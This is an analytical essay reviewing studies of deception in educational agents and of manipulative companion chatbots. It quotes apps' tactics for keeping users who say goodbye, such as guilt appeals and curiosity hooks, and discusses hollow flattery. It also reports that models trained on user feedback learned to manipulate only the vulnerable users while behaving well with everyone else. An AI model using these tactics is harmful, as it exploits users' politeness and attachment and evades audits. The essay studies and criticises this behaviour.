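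Other systems already contain all the material they appear to learn. Borjigin designed agents for Virtual Singapura, a game about topics such as diffusion and osmosis. Educators load the subject matter into the agent's knowledge base before the game, but the agent then behaves as a "naive" learning companion with students. In Danaher's terms this is hidden state deception, because the agent conceals a capacity. Borjigin also gave the agents displays of emotion, on the grounds that existing teachable agents were not believable enough to arouse students' empathy. Students who teach such an agent may therefore falsely believe that it doesn't know the subject and that it feels the emotions it displays.

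Designers can also script an agent's confidence. *Design of teachable agents and feedback in educational software*, a thesis focused on students who perform poorly or doubt themselves, describes agents that expressed high or low self-efficacy (belief in their own ability to succeed) in a chat with the student. A program could report its confidence truthfully, for instance by saying how many of its last ten answers were right. But if the designer decides beforehand that the agent will sound unsure, the student can't learn from its doubts how well the teaching is going.

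Language models involve even more pretence. A model playing a pupil has to feign ignorance, because its training text will normally have covered any school subject many times. It has no equivalent of Betty's map to limit what it can say, so it depends on instructions to make mistakes and accept corrections. It may slip and correctly use a rule the student hasn't taught it yet. A student who takes the act literally could then wrongly conclude that an explanation had worked.

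Feigned ignorance is the mildest of these pretences. Teachers constantly ask questions they know the answers to, such as what the capital of Peru is, and ten-year-olds understand this. The pretence becomes more serious if a child believes that the agent depends on the lesson, and so stays at the screen for its sake or feels guilty when it fails. This concerns attachment as much as teaching.

### False progress reports and hidden information

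The boldest defence of deceiving students is Sjödén's *When Lying, Hiding and Deceiving Promotes Learning* (2020). It gives three examples of how AI could help students learn by not telling them the whole truth. False information about their progress may persuade them to finish a task they would otherwise give up. Showing information to the teacher but not to students may spare the students mental effort and help the teacher plan. And students may try harder if they are mistaken about what a task is or what they are interacting with, as can happen with virtual agents.

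Hiding information is the easiest of these to defend. A teacher who can see that a student has confused area with perimeter four times doesn't have to show the student the tally. The student isn't deceived if everyone knows that the teacher sees more than the class does. But the program would be deceiving the student if the student asked what it had recorded and it gave a false answer.

False progress reports are much harder to justify, because students use them to make decisions. Suppose a program tells a discouraged student that she has mastered most of a chapter when she has mastered a third of it. She may well keep going that evening, but she may also decide that she doesn't need help and spend the next day revising something else. The false report can't encourage her without also misleading her about how to spend her time. The program could instead show her a real improvement, such as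 getting three more problems right than last week, which may encourage her just as much.

Sjödén discusses how such examples conflict with fairness, accountability and transparency, and he doesn't conclude that programs should be free to lie. He argues that teachers need better support for making these decisions ethically, and presents the groundwork for a system of "augmented ethics" to provide it. This seems right, if incomplete. Teachers may not know that the progress bar in a program they buy overstates progress, but if they do know, they are best placed to judge whether a particular student would resent it. Holmes, Porayska-Pomsta and colleagues (2021) make a related point in *Ethics of AI in Education*, that researchers' wish to help students learn does not by itself make their work ethical.

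Sjödén's examples show how deception could help. Whether it does is a separate matter, and the classroom experiments bear on it unevenly.

### Does the pupil have to learn anything?

If students try harder because they believe the agent is learning, it might matter whether it really learns. Månsson and Haake tested this with 94 fifth- and sixth-grade pupils from five classes in Sweden. The pupils used Guardians of History, a game in which they visit historical scenes and people and then teach a time elf called Timy what they have found out. One version of Timy retained only the latest facts it had been exposed to. The other built up associations, and its certainty about a fact increased gradually and affected its behaviour.

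The two versions did not differ significantly. However, pupils who thought Timy more intelligent also reported a stronger protégé effect (a high correlation, r = 0.64). This might suggest that designers should focus on making the agent look clever and worry less about how it learns.

Both measures came from a questionnaire, and as Månsson and Haake point out, a child who liked Timy or enjoyed the lesson might give high marks on both. More importantly, the protégé effect didn't correlate with scores on the knowledge test. If the questionnaire measured the effect properly, the children who felt most committed to teaching Timy didn't know more history. Månsson and Haake think the questionnaire may need more checking. Either way, the result gives designers little reason to create an illusion of intelligence.

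*Teaching social robots* (2025), from the University of Waterloo in Canada, studied the agent's mistakes. The researchers told 114 children aged 8 to 11 that they wanted to know how robots learn, and that a small humanoid robot called Beta needed to learn where different aliens live. The children had a chart that sorted the aliens by planet, country, province and city. They showed Beta 20 cards, asked where each alien came from, and could teach it after every answer.

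The robot, Beta, learned nothing, because a researcher behind a one-way mirror was operating it from a script. For some children, its answers were always right. For others, it made typical mistakes, getting new material wrong and then answering correctly once it had the information. For the rest, it did the reverse, answering correctly about things nobody had taught it and incorrectly about things it should have known by then. Beta made the same number of errors for both groups that saw mistakes.

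Afterwards the researchers took the chart away and asked the children to place eight aliens themselves:

| Beta's behaviour | Children | Teaching acts per opportunity | Average test score (out of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 37 | 1.31 | 4.43 |
| Typical mistakes | 39 | 1.78 | 4.69 |
| Atypical mistakes | 38 | 1.72 | 5.87 |

Children taught more when Beta made mistakes of either kind, but only the atypical mistakes clearly improved their own learning, by more than one alien in eight. The extra teaching doesn't explain the difference, since the typical mistakes prompted just as much. The researchers suspect the atypical mistakes surprised the children and made them pay closer attention.

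However, children who taught the atypical robot were worse at judging how much they had learned. Their estimates had almost no correlation with how well they did (r = 0.01), compared with r = 0.52 among children whose robot made no mistakes. Students who can't tell what they know will have trouble deciding what to study next, so a teacher who used such a robot would need to follow it with a test.

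The children in all three groups heard the same story about a robot that needed to learn, so the story can't explain the differences between the groups. Only the pattern of the robot's mistakes varied. The experiment therefore doesn't show that deceiving the children helped, even though a robot that feigned ignorance got the best results. If the mistakes helped by surprising the children, they might have worked just as well on children who knew that Beta was making them on purpose. Those children might even have watched more closely, to spot the mistakes.

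### A robot with friends and a robot without

*Fictional vs. Factual Robot Tutor Dialogue Can Shape Child Social-Emotional Learning* (Wright, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of pretence, a study in Chicago of 52 pupils aged 9 and 10 from three schools. The subject was how to solve problems between people in four steps: saying what the problem is, thinking of solutions, exploring their outcomes and picking one. The classes had already covered this with their teachers.

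The researchers randomly divided the pupils into three groups. The first group had four individual lessons over two weeks with a robot that talked about its made-up friends and feelings and presented the problems in the lesson as things that had happened to it. The second group had the same lessons with a robot that said it had no friends or feelings and told the same stories about other people. Both robots used the same voice, movements and questions. The third group had only their ordinary classes.

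The fiction created false beliefs. Fourteen of the 17 children who had lessons with the fictional robot said that it had friends. On a scale from 0 to 3, they rated it 1.12 on average for having feelings, while the children taught by the factual robot rated theirs 0.17. The factual robot said that it had no friends, but 15 of its 18 pupils still answered that maybe it did.

The pupils took a test before and after the two weeks. To allow for different starting points, Wright and colleagues calculated each child's gain as a share of the points the child could still have gained:

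gain = (score after − score before) / (9 − score before)

A child who went from 5 to 7 out of 9 would therefore have a gain of 0.5.

| Group | Average score before | Average score after | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional robot | 5.67 | 7.20 | 0.42 |
| Factual robot | 4.65 | 6.88 | 0.56 |
| No robot | 4.76 | 5.24 | −0.21 |

The last gain is negative even though the average score rose, because the formula heavily weights drops from near the top of the scale. A drop from 8 to 6, for example, gives a gain of −2.

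Children who had lessons with either robot did significantly better than those without. But they also had four extra lessons, and a human or a tablet might have done as well, so this doesn't show that robots are good tutors. To test whether pretending helps, we need to compare the two robots, and the gains of their pupils did not differ significantly. Wright and colleagues conclude that the gains were equivalent, but their calculation seems to treat any difference smaller than 0.5 as negligible, and the fictional robot's pupils gained less than that in total. The likely range for the true difference runs from 0.11 in favour of the fictional robot to 0.39 in favour of the factual one. So the trial can't show that the two taught equally well, but it makes a large advantage for the fictional robot unlikely.

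In the third and fourth lessons, the children used ideas from the lesson more often when talking with the factual robot. A language model scored their speech for this, and its scores agreed well with those of human graders. There was no clear difference in the first two lessons. In the third, children scored 0.72 points per utterance with the factual robot and 0.49 with the fictional one, and in the fourth they scored 0.79 and 0.47.

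This may mean that the factual robot's pupils had understood more. But the fictional robot's invented feelings may instead have distracted the children or made them less comfortable using the language of the lesson, as Wright and colleagues suggest in the University of Chicago's *does a robot need to pretend to be human?* The last two lessons were about judging and choosing solutions, and the fictional robot presented the problems as its own. Telling someone that they handled a quarrel with a friend badly is awkward, so polite children may have avoided that language. If politeness is the reason, the fiction worked as intended, but treating the robot like a person got in the way of the exercise.

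The researchers had expected the fictional robot to be more engaging, which is the usual reason for giving robots a personality. They found no difference in how close the children felt to the robot, how much they enjoyed the lessons or how much they told it about themselves. In other studies they cite, children felt less close to a robot that said it was a machine and trusted it less. The robots in those studies played games or told stories, and closeness may matter less in a lesson. The trial was also short and had fewer than half of the planned 111 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on enjoyment.

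Even so, the burden of proof has shifted to those who think an invented life story helps, because lessons about friendship and feelings are where one would most expect it to.

### Twenty-two pupils and the penguins of Suriname

Pretence is easy in classrooms partly because students trust whatever is teaching them. *Deception detection in educational AI* (Salem and Sumi, 2024) tested whether students would notice if a teaching robot said false things, as language models sometimes do. Twenty-two pupils aged 14 and 15 at a Japanese middle school heard ten short talks, eight deceptive and two truthful, from Furhat, a robotic head with a projected face. In one deceptive talk, the robot said that Suriname was a cold country where people ate penguins for dinner and held a day of penguins every Tuesday. In another, it said that people in Nagoya had acquired a gene against sugarcane allergy during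 the "Famous Bear Battle".

Most of the pupils thought the robot was telling the truth. Half saw a realistic human face and half saw an anime face, and those who saw the human face were more likely to believe the robot completely. Only one comment from that group expressed any suspicion, and it came from a pupil who didn't think people could eat penguins. The pupils who saw the anime face raised more doubts, and one compared the robot to a telemarketer. When the researchers revealed the deception at the end, all the pupils were surprised.

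Salem and Sumi recommend anime faces for teaching robots, partly because they protect students from deception and partly because students learn more from them. The evidence for both claims is thin. Only 11 pupils saw each face, the human face was also more expressive, and some comparisons treated several answers from the same pupil as if they came from different people. The difference in learning was not statistically significant (average scores of 0.59 and 0.48 out of 1). Learning here mostly meant remembering what the robot had said, and a pupil could score well by writing that Suriname was famous for its penguins, so even a real advantage could have meant remembering more false claims.

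The experiment doesn't show that robots are especially persuasive either, because no other pupils heard the same stories from a human teacher or textbook. Pupils who hear an odd fact in a lesson, with no chance to look it up, have good reason to believe it. Asking them afterwards whether the robot had told the truth also hinted that it might not have, so they could ordinarily trust the robot even more.

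This trust is a reason for caution about Sjödén's suggestions. Because students would believe a false progress report, it would probably work, but they also probably wouldn't discover the mistake by themselves.

Salem and Sumi got permission from the pupils and the school but didn't ask the parents. They relied on a university checklist, which indicated that the study was safe enough not to need ethical approval. They reasoned partly that the explanation at the end would undo the deception. It probably did for most of the content, but nobody tested the pupils again later to see whether they still believed the false claim about penguins. Goel's team had sought an ethics board's permission to deceive adults about who was answering questions on deadlines. It's hard to see why deceiving 14-year-olds about geography and health should need less.

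### What people would let a teacher get away with

In *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, Cruz, Chen and colleagues surveyed Americans online in early 2023 about deceiving learners for their own good. They ran three surveys and kept the answers of 86, 82 and 78 people. The first was about human deceivers and the other two were about robots, with videos added in the last.

There were three kinds of lesson. In the first, a 70-year-old is learning to sort pills, and the instructor can give false encouragement when it is going badly. In the second, a child is learning to swim, and the teacher promises to catch the child after a jump into the deep end but doesn't intend to. In the third, a child or a 70-year-old is playing the board game Connect 4 against someone who could lose on purpose or let them cheat. Each person answered several versions of each question, and the table gives the share of answers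 that accepted deception.

| Lesson | Human deceiver | Robot, text only | Robot, with video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill sorting, older adult | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Swimming, child | 29% | 18% | 33% (no video for this one) |
| Connect 4, older adult | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Connect 4, child | 71% | 51% | 51% |

Most respondents rejected deception about pills and swimming, whether by a human or a robot. For the board game, a clear majority accepted deception by a human, but opinion on robots was close to evenly divided. Cruz and colleagues conclude that people judge deception by robots and humans similarly. The results for the game with an older adult fit that conclusion, but respondents seem to have been considerably more accepting of a human than a robot losing to a child on purpose. Different people took each survey, so some of this gap may be due to chance.

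Risk is the obvious explanation for the pattern, and participants often mentioned it. Among those who rejected all deception about pills, between 48% and 65% wrote that mistakes could cause serious harm or death. But the lessons also differ in whether and when the learner discovers the deception. The child discovers the lie about swimming within seconds, after hitting the water and finding nobody there. In the survey about human teachers, more than a third of those who rejected this lie said that the child would learn to distrust adults. Someone who is falsely praised for sorting pills might never find out, and then the danger is that they go home believing they can do it.

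People also disagreed about what the learner was supposed to learn. Those who would let a child win at Connect 4 wrote that it was only a game, or that winning was fun and built confidence. Many who would not let the child win wrote that the child would never learn to play, or to lose gracefully. Both groups may be right, depending on whether the goal is to enjoy the game or to get better at it.

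As in Rosero's survey about Maria, the people who approved weren't the ones the robot would deceive. Their reasons are still useful to a teacher. Participants tolerated deception most when they thought nothing important depended on it, but a learner needs accurate feedback on whatever the lesson is meant to teach.

### When a lesson needs a false belief

Before misleading a student, a designer should work out what the false belief is for. With a teachable agent, the belief is supposed to make the student explain things, look for errors and take responsibility for the result. People also do all of this when they know they are pretending. Children give lessons to dolls, and medical students take histories from actors playing patients.

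Instead of telling children that Beta needed to learn about aliens, the Waterloo researchers could have said, "Beta is a robot that we control. It's going to play a pupil and make some mistakes, and your job is to put it right." We don't know whether this would have worked as well, because none of these experiments compared children who believed the agent was ignorant with children who knew it was playing a part. It would be easy to test this by giving half of the children the original introduction and half the honest one, and keeping everything else the same. If the second group learned as much, there would be no reason to use the original introduction again, and if they learned less, teachers would at least know how much less.

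Until then, the honest introduction seems the better default. It would also remove a worry about agents that play dumb, since a child who knows the pupil is acting has less reason to pity it or to take a correct answer as proof of good teaching. The Chicago children who thought a robot without friends might have some anyway suggest that one sentence at the start won't be enough, and that the agent should be ready to step out of its role when a child sincerely asks about it.

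An assistant that answers questions about deadlines has even less need to pretend, because a due date is just as useful to students when it comes from a program.

Some lessons do require students to hold a false belief, because they are about how people behave when they suspect nothing. Suppose a teacher wants a class to discover how readily they believe a chatbot. If she announces that one of today's answers will be false, the students will check all of them, which is good practice but won't show them how readily they believe it. The first time, she has to give no warning that day. She can still ask the students and their parents at the start of the year whether they accept an occasional unannounced exercise, choose a falsehood that nobody will act on, and correct it before the class goes home. After that, the students know it can happen, so later rounds can be an open game, as the hunt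 for Georgia Tech's hidden assistant became.

A false progress report also depends on the student believing it, since a progress bar they know is wrong won't encourage them. But here the false belief only keeps the student working, and it does so by misinforming them about their progress, which they need to know to work well. If students keep giving up when they see how much work is left, the tasks are probably too long, and the teacher can shorten them.

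## How companion apps press users to stay

When a companion app delays someone who has just said goodbye, the delay benefits the company but usually not the user. Researchers call this a dark pattern, a design that steers users against their own intentions for the operator's benefit. A false progress report, by contrast, at least keeps a student working towards something they want to finish.

### What the companies earn from

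Companion apps make money from advertisements, subscriptions and in-app purchases, and they earn more when people stay longer and come back. Some companies therefore train their chatbots to keep people engaged. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company behind the app Chai used records of users' conversations to train a second model that scored how engaging a reply was likely to be. The app then discarded the chatbot's low-scoring drafts. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer, and user retention rose by more than 30%. But conversations can become longer because people enjoy the replies or because they find them hard to walk away from.

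Training chatbots on consumers' preferences is likely to produce flattery. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, point out that these chatbots may praise users or echo their beliefs, which pleases users in the short term but may distort what they believe. *AI Watchdog* (2026) counts "hollow flattery", such as "You're so insightful!", as a dark pattern. Users learn nothing about their ideas from hollow praise, which the chatbot would give anyone, but it can make the app more pleasant company than a friend who disagrees.

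Other apps use the companion's affection to sell things. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) followed a script to examine five popular apps. In Replika, the user's companion stands in the background of the subscription screen and expresses pleasure when the user buys things for it. Paradot announced that it was forming memories of the user, then showed an upgrade offer when the user clicked to see them. Replika, Paradot and Linky give the relationship a level, which rises as the user does certain things and unlocks features such as more "intimacy". All three also give a daily reward in the app's own currency, and Linky shows this reward on the subscription screen.

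The researchers disagreed about whether it was a dark pattern for a character to thank a user after a purchase. Shop assistants also thank customers, and people generally don't mind. But people buy presents for someone else to enjoy, and if the companion feels nothing, only the company benefits from the user's present.

Rauh and colleagues also told each app that they were going to unsubscribe and delete it. Nomi's character begged the user not to go and said it "would miss you deeply", while HiWaifu's sent a slightly reproachful message and walked away. These are single messages, so they don't show how often apps respond this way.

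### The goodbye as an opportunity

Some people say goodbye to chatbots. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye", "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an early online chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a wellness companion. The third set came from an earlier experiment in which people talked to a companion every day for a week, and 11.8% of its 2,198 conversations contained a goodbye.

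The goodbye rate passed 50% in some of the longest conversations. De Freitas and colleagues infer that more involved users are especially likely to say goodbye. That may be true, but they searched whole conversations for any of 60 farewell expressions, and a longer conversation has more chances to contain one.

Users who say goodbye instead of just closing the app give it warning, and they are still there to read a reply. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas called the goodbye "a voluntary signal that you're about to leave the app". People usually exchange a few more words when they part, and it is rude to walk off in the middle, so a reply sent at that moment can use the user's politeness to keep them in the conversation.

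### What six apps replied

To find out what apps do with this moment, De Freitas and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o play the user. It chatted with an app for four exchanges and then sent a goodbye from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers did this 200 times on each of six popular apps and read the replies. They sorted the ones they considered manipulative into six tactics:

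| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Claiming to be hurt (a guilt appeal) | "I exist solely for you, remember?" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss (a curiosity hook) | "By the way I took a selfie today… Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
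| Refusing to let the user go | The character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on as if the user hadn't said it | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.

PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish never did. It belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its charter, and was the only one of the six apps that didn't sell premium extras at the time. This fits the idea that the tactics come from commercial incentives. But Flourish was also the only app designed around mental health, which may better explain why it didn't use them.

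The paper gives two overall figures. The main text gives 37.4%, which is 374 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps other than Flourish. The abstract gives 43% of all 1,200 replies, but the rate with Flourish included is 31%. The 43% may come from leaving out both Flourish and Chai, which gives 347 of 800. Summaries of a revised version, in Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026) and HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), give "over one-third", so 37% is the figure to use.

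Even that figure may be too high for ordinary use. GPT-4o played the user, although the abstract calls these "real farewells". It had instructions to ask follow-up questions and encourage engaging replies, but it left after four exchanges. "You're leaving already?" is a natural reply to that, and this was the most common tactic. Guilt appeals and refusals to let the user go are much harder to excuse, but they appeared in at most 13% of the replies from the five apps.

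### Whether the tactics work

De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments with 3,458 American adults (the abstract says 3,300). In the first, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie, which ran on GPT-4. They then saw a message saying that their time was up and had to choose a goodbye to send. Some received a kind farewell in reply, and others one of five manipulative lines based on the audit. The only tactic the researchers didn't test was ignoring the goodbye. Participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

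All five lines kept people in the chat longer than the kind farewell did. After the kind farewell, people sent a further 0.23 messages on average and left within 16 seconds. After the curiosity hook, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing", they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. This comparison seems to be the source of the paper's headline claim that manipulation increases activity after a goodbye by up to 14 times, although these averages give a ratio closer to 16.

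The ratio is large mainly because the baseline is low. An average of 0.23 means that at least three quarters of the people who got the kind farewell wrote nothing more. The hook kept people chatting 82 seconds longer, and the guilt appeal 26 seconds longer. These gains are small for one evening, but an app could repeat the tactics daily.

The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of manipulation from that of inviting a reply. A kind farewell closes a conversation, while "I want to say one more thing" leaves the other person waiting to hear what it is. No group received an innocent question, such as what the user was having for dinner, which might also have kept people talking. The participants also hadn't decided to leave, because the software told them to say goodbye. However, they didn't know they would earn a small bonus for staying, so they had little reason to linger.

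Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. The researchers calculated which of these ratings could statistically account for the extra activity. Curiosity accounted for some of the effect of the hook. For all five lines, anger was associated with more messages and more words but not with more time, which suggests that annoyed people sent a quick retort and left. Neither expected enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the extra activity.

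The second experiment, with 1,160 people, tested only the hook. The hook raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left expected enjoyment almost unchanged at about 57. It worked equally well after five and fifteen minutes of conversation.

Curiosity and anger probably don't fully explain why participants kept replying, and some may have done so out of politeness. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that 43% of these participants replied politely, while 75% repeated that they were leaving. Even among those who answered the guilt appeal, just over half were polite. After several pleas from Jessie, one participant wrote "You take care of yourself too". The questionnaire had no question about politeness, so the researchers could not detect its effect in their statistical analysis.

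### What the tactics cost the company

In the third experiment, 1,137 people read a single goodbye and the reply from an invented company's app. They rated how likely they would be to stop using the app and to speak badly of it. The table shows their ratings beside the results of the first experiment. The two experiments used slightly different neutral replies.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Seconds stayed | Would stop using the app (0 to 100) | Would speak badly of it (0 to 100) |
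|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or kind | 0.23 | 16 | 46 | 35 |
| Curiosity hook | 3.60 | 98 | 43 | 36 |
| Refusing to let the user go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 | 67 |
| Pressing for an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 | 52 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 | 39 |
| Guilt appeal | 0.93 | 42 | 70 | 62 |

The guilt appeal kept users on the app for the least extra time and was among the most damaging tactics to the company's reputation. Participants were also more inclined to hold the company legally liable for it. The hook kept users the longest, and the researchers could not detect any harm to the company from using it.

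A company that cares only about these numbers would drop the guilt and keep appealing to users' curiosity, and some advice to businesses could support that choice. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that firms should seriously consider whether to keep using such tactics, or "consider maybe only using some of them rather than others". The company msg global, where one of his co-authors works, advises businesses to favour "positive, polite, curiosity-driven prompts" over guilt and coercion. This may be sound advice about reputation, but following it would replace the tactics that users resent with the one that keeps them chatting longest.

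### Did anyone design this?

De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers wrote these tactics into the chatbots' instructions or training produced them, which could have happened without anyone intending it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that language models trained to win approval from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate them. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target those users and behave properly with everyone else. If companion apps did the same, an audit whose simulated users all seemed cheerful and secure would miss it.

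Giving a model a companion role may be enough to produce harmful behaviour, even without such training. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models only a description of the companion they were to play. Another model played users who tried to draw out harmful behaviour, such as manipulation and control. The companions behaved harmfully in 9.8% of conversations with one exchange and in 28.1% of those with seven. Real users would probably see lower rates, since the simulated users were trying to provoke harm. But the rise suggests that four exchanges may be too few to reveal an app's worst behaviour.

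Chai's developers had published their method of training for longer conversations, yet of the five apps that pressed users to stay when they said goodbye, Chai did so least often. This doesn't fit the idea that training for engagement leads to such pressure, though the app may have changed a great deal in the two years between the studies.

Some users may also want a clingy companion. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters shown on the screen, and users write the characters on Character.ai. Linky has a category called "Yandere", which Rauh and colleagues describe as tending towards possessive and obsessive relationships. Someone who chooses a jealous boyfriend character may be disappointed if he accepts a goodbye calmly. Role-play could therefore explain part of the high rates on PolyBuzz and Talkie, though their operators still decide which characters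 to show new users.

The origin of these tactics affects how much a company is to blame at first, but it matters less once the company knows about them. As with the greeting "I missed you today", a company that tests several goodbyes and keeps the one that gets users to stay has chosen that message, no matter who or what wrote it. Rauh and colleagues use a definition of "dark pattern" that applies regardless of the designer's intent.

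### Guilt appeals to people who know better

Michal Luria, who studies dark patterns in chatbots at the Center for Democracy and Technology, says in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that almost all users know they are talking to an AI, but knowing doesn't change how they respond. If that's right, most people who read "Please don't leave, I need you!" aren't deceived, so something other than deception must explain what is wrong with showing it to them.

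A companion app's guilt appeal counts as manipulation on the trickery account, because the guilt is unwarranted, and perhaps on the pressure account too. This holds whether or not the user believes that the companion will suffer, because the appeal uses a social reflex. Similarly, if someone waves a rubber snake in your face so that you flinch and lose your place in the queue, he wrongs you even if you know the snake is rubber, because he uses your reflex to get something you hadn't agreed to give him.

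The appeal also gives the user no relevant reason to stay. A reminder such as "You asked me to remind you about your tablets" delays the user too, but for a purpose the user chose.

The appeal held people for only 26 seconds, and one participant answered "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". The participants had known Jessie for a quarter of an hour, and De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that guilt would matter much in such brief encounters, because it typically arises between people who are already close. The appeal is more likely to work on someone who has confided in the same companion every night for a year, but none of the three experiments included anyone like that.

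Users who chose a clingy character for fun have little reason to complain, as long as the character lets them leave when they say they are serious about going.

### Whether a curiosity hook is worse

De Freitas told Karpas that curiosity hooks are particularly pernicious because people are "not very good at detecting that they're being manipulated" by them. If manipulation is defined as hidden influence, these hooks are a clearer case of it than begging, because users notice when a companion begs them to stay.

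His own results suggest that the hook is only partly hidden. Participants in the third experiment rated it as significantly more manipulative than the neutral reply, although this didn't make them want to leave the app. They were reading the exchange on a page and were asked about manipulation, and someone in the middle of a conversation may be less alert to it. According to the HBS AI Institute's summary, curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation if they perceive a manipulative intent. The hook therefore depends partly on users not thinking about its purpose, whereas people may answer a guilt appeal out of politeness even if they find it creepy.

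Jessie's hook was the same for everyone who received it, whatever they had been talking about, so there was no "one more thing" to tell until the participant asked and the model made one up. The hook was therefore a small false promise as well as a manipulation. Arousing curiosity isn't wrong in itself. Novelists end chapters on cliffhangers, and a friend who remembers one more thing at the door has something to say. An app that has something to tell the user can include it in the farewell, such as "Goodbye, and don't forget that your sister's train gets in at nine."

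The hook deserves more attention from regulators than the guilt appeal, even though the guilt appeal is crueller and probably more dangerous to people who are attached to their companion. The guilt appeal annoys users, so companies have a reason to drop it. They have no such reason to drop the hook, and users who don't notice the hook can't avoid it.

### Eight weeks of hidden argument

A large experiment on political opinion found that open persuasion worked better than hidden persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose chatbot and recruited 3,160 people, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever there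 was a natural opening in a conversation. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, and the 1-point shift could easily have been chance.

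One reason is that the chatbot seldom made the hidden argument. It raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. When the chatbot did raise it, it usually did so in passing, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 when it argued openly. Users whose habits led to more of these remarks were no more persuaded than the rest.

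Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to go on using it. Participants rated the open conversation as far more of an attempt to persuade them, yet it changed their views about ten times as much. Noticing an influence evidently doesn't protect people from it, as the polite replies to Jessie's pleas also suggest. The size of an effect also doesn't show how wrong the influence is. The open conversation changed more minds, but it gave people arguments they could see and assess.

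These results are only partly reassuring about companion apps. A chatbot can slip in an argument about basic income only when a suitable topic comes up, but a companion app can press a user to stay whenever they say goodbye. Getting someone to send one more message is also much easier than changing their mind about government policy. And the hidden argument made people feel less warmly towards the chatbot, whereas De Freitas and colleagues found no such effect from the curiosity hook.

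However, Velez and colleagues also show how much an effect can shrink outside a paid session. The farewell experiments were paid sessions too, each with a single goodbye. Regular users might learn to ignore a companion's "one more thing" within a week, or they might grow fonder of the companion and find it harder to leave each time. To find out, someone would have to vary how companions respond to real users' goodbyes over several months. Companies that already test their chatbots' replies on thousands of people could easily do this.

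## How attachment forms and when it becomes harmful

Regular users of companion apps may have months of conversation behind them, and some feel closer to the companion than to their friends.

Attachment theory, which began as an account of infants and their caregivers, holds that people in distress seek out a particular figure for safety and comfort. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users of companion apps show all four signs of this kind of attachment. They try to stay close to the companion, suffer when they lose it, turn to it for comfort, and draw enough confidence from it to get on with the rest of their lives. De Freitas concedes that the evidence is weakest for the last sign. Of the four, that sign would best show that the attachment is good for users.

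### From first use to dependence

Attachment to a companion seems to build up in steps, although people can skip some of them and most stop well short of dependence.

Attachment starts with humanlike cues, such as a sense of humour. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured how much such cues matter. They found a direction in a language model's internal calculations that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. They could make the model warmer or colder, on a scale from −1 to +1, by adding or subtracting this direction. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

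On 100-point scales, people who used the warm versions felt 10 points better understood than people who used the cold ones, and 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Attachment peaked at a warmth of about +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 scored about +0.3, not far below that peak.

A chatbot's voice has less effect on dependence than one might expect. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, either by typing or by talking to a neutral or an expressive voice. People spent longest with the expressive voice, about 6 minutes a day compared with 4 for text. But among people who spent the same amount of time, those who typed were more dependent. This comparison may understate the voice's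 effect, because someone who typed for six minutes a day, above the average for text, was probably keener to use the chatbot than someone who talked for six.

Users also differ in how readily they see a chatbot as humanlike. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found that people who began the study wanting company or someone to talk to attributed more human qualities to Replika over the next three weeks (a correlation of 0.40). Loneliness made no difference. These cues may therefore most affect people who are looking for company, however lonely they are.

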